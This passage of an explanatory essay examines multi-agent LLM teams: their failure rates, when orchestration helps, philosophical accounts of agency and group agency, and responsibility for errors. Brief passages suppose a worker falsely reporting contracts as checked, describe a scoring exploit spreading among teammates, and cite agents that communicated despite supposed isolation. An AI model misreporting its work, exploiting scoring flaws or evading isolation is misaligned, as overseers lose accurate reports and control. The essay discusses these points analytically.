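All these gains depend on telling better results from worse ones. Park and colleagues found that two communicating agents did no better than two separate ones on a set of command-line tasks where the available feedback may not rank partial solutions reliably.

Total token use also kept rising as teams grew in the app-building tests reported in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), although tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents.

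### How teams fail

Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied more than 1,600 runs of seven frameworks on coding, mathematics and general tasks. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov summarise the 14 kinds of failure they found, in three groups:

- system design, such as ambiguous specifications, unclear roles or missing constraints
- misalignment between agents, such as failed communication, conflicting objectives or different versions of the facts
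- verification, such as missing or inadequate checks of the output.

According to that summary, 79% of failures came from problems with specification and coordination rather than from the limits of the model. These causes can overlap, though, since a better model might have asked what an ambiguous instruction meant.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,211 failed debates. In 94.9% of them the agents failed to recover from an error, and in 83.4% they had trouble reaching a sound consensus, for instance because they agreed too early. The first figure is high partly by definition, because a group that ends with a wrong answer has failed to correct it.

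Errors in reasoning were equally common in the failed debates and in 500 successful debates used for comparison, appearing in 35% of each. A wrong framing of the problem that persisted through the debate appeared in 60% of failures but only 8% of successes. Many of the group-level problems began in the second round, when agents first read one another's answers.

Increasing a team from three to seven agents did not significantly reduce failures, but giving agents a search tool did, lowering the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions. Teams of identical models also recovered less often than mixed teams, which Pitre and colleagues attribute to shared blind spots. For build D, access to the certificate register probably matters more than three extra workers.

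An orchestrator can also waste good work when it combines results. *OrchestraBench* cites a test on graduate-level science questions in which at least one agent had the right answer 95.5% of the time, but the team's final answer was right only 87.4% of the time. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 problems of eight types and found that combining results was usually their weakest skill. Running more subagents in parallel did not necessarily save more time. Kimi K2.5 ran the most, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved more time with slightly fewer.

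Only one of the ten orchestrators, Claude Haiku 4.5, also worked alone on the same problems. It averaged 33.1 as an orchestrator and 23.8 alone. It did better as an orchestrator on six of the eight types of problem, but worse on downloading batches of files. The largest gain, from 16.1 to 40.4, was on questions about collections of more than 24 documents, averaging over 200,000 tokens. This is good evidence that separate contexts help, although Gao and colleagues did not hold cost constant and the orchestrator could assign work to other models.

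Communication can spread bad solutions as well as good ones. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes. If that solution had exploited a flaw in the scoring, the exploit would have spread through the shared forum just as fast. In build D, a worker might report contracts as checked without opening them. The other workers would not copy this shortcut from it, because they can't read one another's reports, but the code that counts findings would still accept its false reports.

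### Which tasks suit a team

Five features of a task help predict whether several agents will do better than one.

| Feature | A team is likelier to help if | The contract check |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | The parts can proceed without each other's results | Nearly independent, except where a supplier has two contracts |
| Amount to read | One model would lose track of the material | 400,000 tokens of contracts |
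| Feedback | Software can tell good results from bad ones | Code can detect a missing finding, but not a misread clause |
| Room to improve | A single agent often fails | Probably little, as most contracts are routine |
| Budget | Each agent has enough to make progress alone | About 21 turns per worker |

For this job, the most likely benefits of build D are speed and fewer mistakes on the contracts that build C would read last. Unlike most teams, it also doesn't use more tokens than a single agent, because each worker resends only its own ten contracts. The advantage would shrink if the workers had to debate each finding.

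Many of these measurements come from models that newer ones have surpassed. The main comparison by Kim and colleagues used no models later than GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, although they also tested their predictions for web research on other frontier models. Tran and Kiela used Gemini 2.5, Qwen3 and a DeepSeek-R1 model. Pitre and colleagues tested open-weight models with at most 120 billion parameters, and the best orchestrator in *SwarmBench* was GPT-5.4. The games that Claude Sonnet 4.6 could rarely solve are now easy for GPT-6 Astra, so a team can add almost nothing.

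Teams may remain useful as models improve, because people also give newer models harder tasks. When Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams gained little on tasks that were easy for the model but still clearly beat separate agents on the hard ones. A company that upgrades the model in build D should therefore test build C again with the same new model, since the extra workers may no longer be worth their cost.

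## Whether the agent is the model, the loop or the team

Comparing one agent with several requires counting them, and it is hard to say what counts as one agent. When build D drafts a letter to Northgate Packaging, the agent that decided to write could be the language model, the trained network that produces the text for every worker and for the orchestrator. It could also be one running loop, such as the worker that read contract 17 and reported the insurance as expired. No single worker read both of Northgate's contracts, so the agent could instead be the whole orchestrated team. If an employee sends the letter, the agent might be the team together with the people who use it.

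The model alone is the weakest candidate for the agent. It pursues the contract check only while that task is in its context, and the same network may be serving thousands of other customers at once. The model would be a stronger candidate if the goal were acquired in training, such as scoring well with a grader, because every loop that runs the model could share that goal.

### Four choices behind a verdict

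Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can measure a system's agency without first choosing a reference frame. They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions, which they divide into four, and argue that each depends on a choice by the observer:

- *Boundary.* An agent must be separate from its surroundings, but most agents have several plausible boundaries. Niels Bohr's example was a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. A worker's boundary could enclose only the network, or also the software that draws each token. The network gives the same scores whenever it receives the same context, so the agent is deterministic inside the narrow boundary and random inside the wide one.
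- *Source of action.* A bird flaps its own wings, whereas a wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it. Telling such cases apart requires a causal model, and the verdict can depend on which variables the observer includes.
- *Goals.* Some goal fits any behaviour, even that of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C, so the observer needs a principle for excluding empty goals.
- *Adaptation.* A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, which is adaptation in one sense. In another sense it never adapts, because the same input always leads to the same output.

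A system has agency only if it meets all four conditions, so Abel and colleagues conclude that agency depends on the frame too.

Some of these premises are weaker than the conclusion. For example, the paper claims only that in some cases two plausible sets of variables give opposite verdicts on the source of action, which doesn't show that this happens for every system. Barandiaran and colleagues could also reject the premise about goals, since a bacterium without food dies whatever goal an observer attributes to it.

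The choice of frame doesn't have to be arbitrary, because some frames predict better than others. Treating a worker's loop as the agent helps predict the worker's next search, whereas treating the whole company as the agent hardly helps. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as a possible basis for choosing frames, but leave the question open. Agency can also depend on the frame without being a matter of taste. A car's speed depends on whether one measures it from the road or from another car, yet people who choose the same reference point get the same figure.

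Agency can also be measured within a frame. In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) evolved simulated creatures that catch or avoid falling blocks, each controlled by a network of at most eight nodes. Using the nodes as the variables, they calculated how much of each movement's immediate cause lay in the sensors and how much in the internal nodes. The internal share was larger in creatures with one sensor than in those with two.

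### If actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is good at reducing the flow of water, but it isn't an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

In their main example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It ends up on the side it chooses with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

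*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70.

If the experimenters change *q* to 0.1, the same formula gives 0.30, and a mouse that has learned of the change will choose left. The choice is a decision because the mouse adapts it to the change. If, in a further experiment, the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in how slippery the ice is, which shows that it cares about its position only as a means of getting cheese.

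The system must be able to find out about the change. If a heater began to cool the room, an installed thermostat would keep switching it on, but the thermostat's designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat counts as an agent only together with the process that created it. They say the same of most reinforcement learning policies, which stay fixed after training.

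A worker in build D also has fixed weights, but it can respond to information in its context. Suppose the register starts returning outdated records for searches by supplier number but current ones for searches by certificate number. If the brief includes this information, the worker will probably search by certificate number, so it passes the test for searches.

Now suppose that a letter automatically cancels a supplier's contract instead of requesting a new certificate. The workers' briefs don't mention letters, so their reports stay the same. But if someone tells the orchestrating model about the change, it may ask an employee to review each case before drafting anything. The team therefore passes the test for letters, even though a worker that hasn't been told about the change fails it. The code that merges the findings, considered alone, fails the test like the thermostat, because only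 its programmer would respond to a change.

The choice of variables can change which one appears to be the decision. Kenton and colleagues point out that if a causal model omits a decision but includes its direct effects, their procedure labels those effects as decisions. If an observer records the merged table of findings but not the workers' reports, the table looks like a decision, although ordinary code assembled it. Omitting variables can also change the apparent goal. An observer who records the letters but not whether suppliers renew their insurance will conclude that the team wants to send letters for their own sake.

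### When a group behaves like one agent

The same system can be accurately described as one agent or as two, depending on the level of detail. In actor-critic learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, a critic predicts the reward *R* for each action, and an actor picks the action with the highest prediction, *Y*. The critic minimises its error, (*R* − *Y*)², and the actor maximises *Y*, so neither directly maximises the reward. A detailed causal model therefore contains two agents, while a coarser one with only the actions and their results contains a single agent that maximises *R*.

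Kenton and colleagues accept both models. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) prove that the coarse model is a valid simplification, meaning it predicts the same results as the detailed one under corresponding interventions. More generally, they count a group as one agent when we can predict what it does by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed.

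A shared goal is not enough for this. One of their examples can be adapted to build D. Suppose two workers can each report in an old format or a new one. Two reports in the old format are worth 1 to the team, two in the new format are worth 2, and a mismatch is worth 0. If both workers use the old format, neither can improve the result by switching alone, so they may keep using it. A single agent controlling both reports would always choose the new format. An orchestrator that specifies the format in both briefs makes the team behave like that single agent. Kenton and colleagues' procedure does not make this distinction, because it assigns all the decisions to one agent whenever the decision-makers share a goal. It does so even if one is a human and the other a robot, and they regard this as an error to fix.

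How members combine their choices also matters. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries whose 1,000 citizens voted on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences, then tried to predict each country's new pollution level by treating the country as one agent with its own utility function. They compared these predictions with a baseline that assumed pollution would stay the same.

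| Voting rule | Error when each country is one agent | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total benefit, with payments that encourage honest votes | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| A random citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The single-agent description works well for the first two rules but not at all for the third, though some of the error on the third may come from the difficulty of fitting a model to random outcomes. The experiment makes the reply to Abel and colleagues more concrete, because it measures how much a frame helps. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying their method to teams of language models but have not yet done so.

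### A vote that contradicts itself

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have a more demanding account of group agency. List (2021) explains in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that, on this account, an agent has states that represent how things are and states that represent how it would like them to be, and it acts on both. Companies and courts can meet these conditions through their procedures. Coordination alone does not make a group an agent, so two people who carry a piece of furniture downstairs together are still only two agents.

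A group agent also needs consistent views, which majority voting can't guarantee. *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) illustrates this with three judges in a breach-of-contract case, an example that goes back to Kornhauser and Sager (1986). Majority votes can also be inconsistent when three agents check whether Northgate should get a letter. A letter is due only if the contract is in force, the contract requires insurance, and the insurance has expired.

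| | Contract in force? | Insurance required? | Insurance expired? | Letter due? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent's votes are consistent, but a majority accepts each of the three conditions and a majority rejects the letter that follows from them. According to List, any group that votes separately on logically connected questions risks such contradictions.

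An orchestrator can remove the contradiction only by overruling a majority of the agents. If it derives the answer from their votes on the three conditions, Northgate gets a letter that all three agents oppose. If it takes a vote on the letter alone, it has to reject at least one condition that most of them accept.

The choice also affects accuracy. If each agent is right about each condition 90% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority is right about any one condition 97.2% of the time, as in the earlier vote on a date. When a letter is due, voting on the conditions gives the right answer with probability 0.972³, or about 92%. A single agent gets all three conditions right with probability 0.9³, or 73%, so voting on the letter itself gives the right answer about 82% of the time. But when exactly one condition is false, voting on the conditions produces a mistaken letter in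 2.6% of cases, compared with 1.9% when the agents vote on the letter.

The orchestrating model could also ignore the votes and decide itself, perhaps after rereading the contract. The result would be consistent, but the view would be the orchestrator's, with the workers as advisers. The version of build D that sends each contract to one worker avoids the problem, because there is no vote.

List argues that group agency is real where we can't explain a group's behaviour without it. Build D doesn't clearly meet this standard. If we assume its goal is to check every contract, we can correctly predict that it will reassign contract 23, but we can predict the same thing by reading a few lines of its code. The case for group agency is stronger when the orchestrating model runs in its own loop, because then no short program determines what the team does next.

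A group's judgements can also differ from those its members make alone. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) tested six models on moral dilemmas, both alone and in discussions between two or three models. When helping several people required directly harming one, all six models rated the harm as more acceptable in a group. Testing build D's models one at a time could therefore fail to show what they would recommend together. The result is only weak evidence for a group agent, because the discussion may simply have changed each member's opinion.

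### Counting the people

For defence, CSIS recommends a relational view, in which agency emerges from the arrangement of technology, people and institutions. It contrasts this with an internalist view, which places agency inside a technical system, and an embodied view, which ties agency to a system's interaction with its environment. When a military planning tool recommends a course of action, the recommendation depends on the model and on which databases engineers have connected, and its effect depends on whether junior officers feel able to question it.

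On this view, build D is a different system when an employee checks each letter against the contract than when the employee approves the whole batch unread, even though the software is the same. That is a good reason to include people when deciding how to supervise a system, but it doesn't justify denying that a worker has a goal when the aim is to predict its next search. Anyone who takes the relational view must also decide where the system ends, for example whether it includes the people who maintain the certificate register as well as the employee.

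Where the agent's boundary lies affects who gets credit as well as blame. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for gene editing. In CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested. The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that it had not trained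 Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not access them.

If Mestre is right about the guidance, a causal model containing only the 950 agents leaves out some decisions that people made, and the agents get credit for them. The best evidence of human guidance would be the instructions people gave before and during the search. Researchers could also repeat the search several times, giving the agents only the databases and a general request. If the agents rarely found the same enzymes, human guidance would probably deserve much of the credit for the original result.

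### Who answers for the letter

Suppose the supplier had renewed its insurance, so the letter to Northgate is wrong, and Northgate ends the relationship over it. Treating the model, the loop or the team as the agent draws attention to a different failure in each case.

| Agent | Possible failure | Who may be responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The model | It often misreads renewal certificates | The model's developer |
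| One loop | Its brief never mentioned renewals | Whoever wrote the brief or set up the tools |
| The team | Nothing checked an "expired" finding | Whoever designed the orchestration, and the company that adopted it |
| The team and its users | An employee approved the letter unread | The employee, and managers who left no time to read it |

These answers can all be right at once. In build D the orchestrating model writes the briefs, so responsibility for a faulty brief moves to the people who gave the model that job without adequate checks.

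List holds that any responsible agent, software included, must be able to make moral judgements and act on them, have access to the relevant information, and control its choices. In 2021 he thought existing AI systems did not yet meet these requirements, but he saw no reason in principle why future ones couldn't. People can be responsible for what a system does through their roles in operating, authorising or designing it.

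Individual shares of responsibility may add up to less than the harm seems to warrant. List's example is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, yet the law held no individual responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. List would hold the company itself responsible as a group agent. He also proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system, or a legal representative, is fit to bear responsibility.

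Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, replies that requiring moral AI is too onerous, and that transferring responsibility to others works only under norms of group responsibility that people can justify without reference to AI. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, similarly argues that the AI responsibility gap reduces to collective agency and the problem of many hands, in which many people contribute to a harm and it is hard to say who is responsible. They seem to be right about build D, since the company that uses it can answer for the letter as a group agent, whether or not the software team is one.

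Unplanned coordination makes responsibility harder to trace. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another. Communication alone doesn't create a group agent, but it means an investigator can't explain each agent's actions separately. In such a case, there may be no orchestrator that assigned the joint work and no person who approved it. Responsibility then falls mainly on the people who designed the isolation and those who decided to rely on it.
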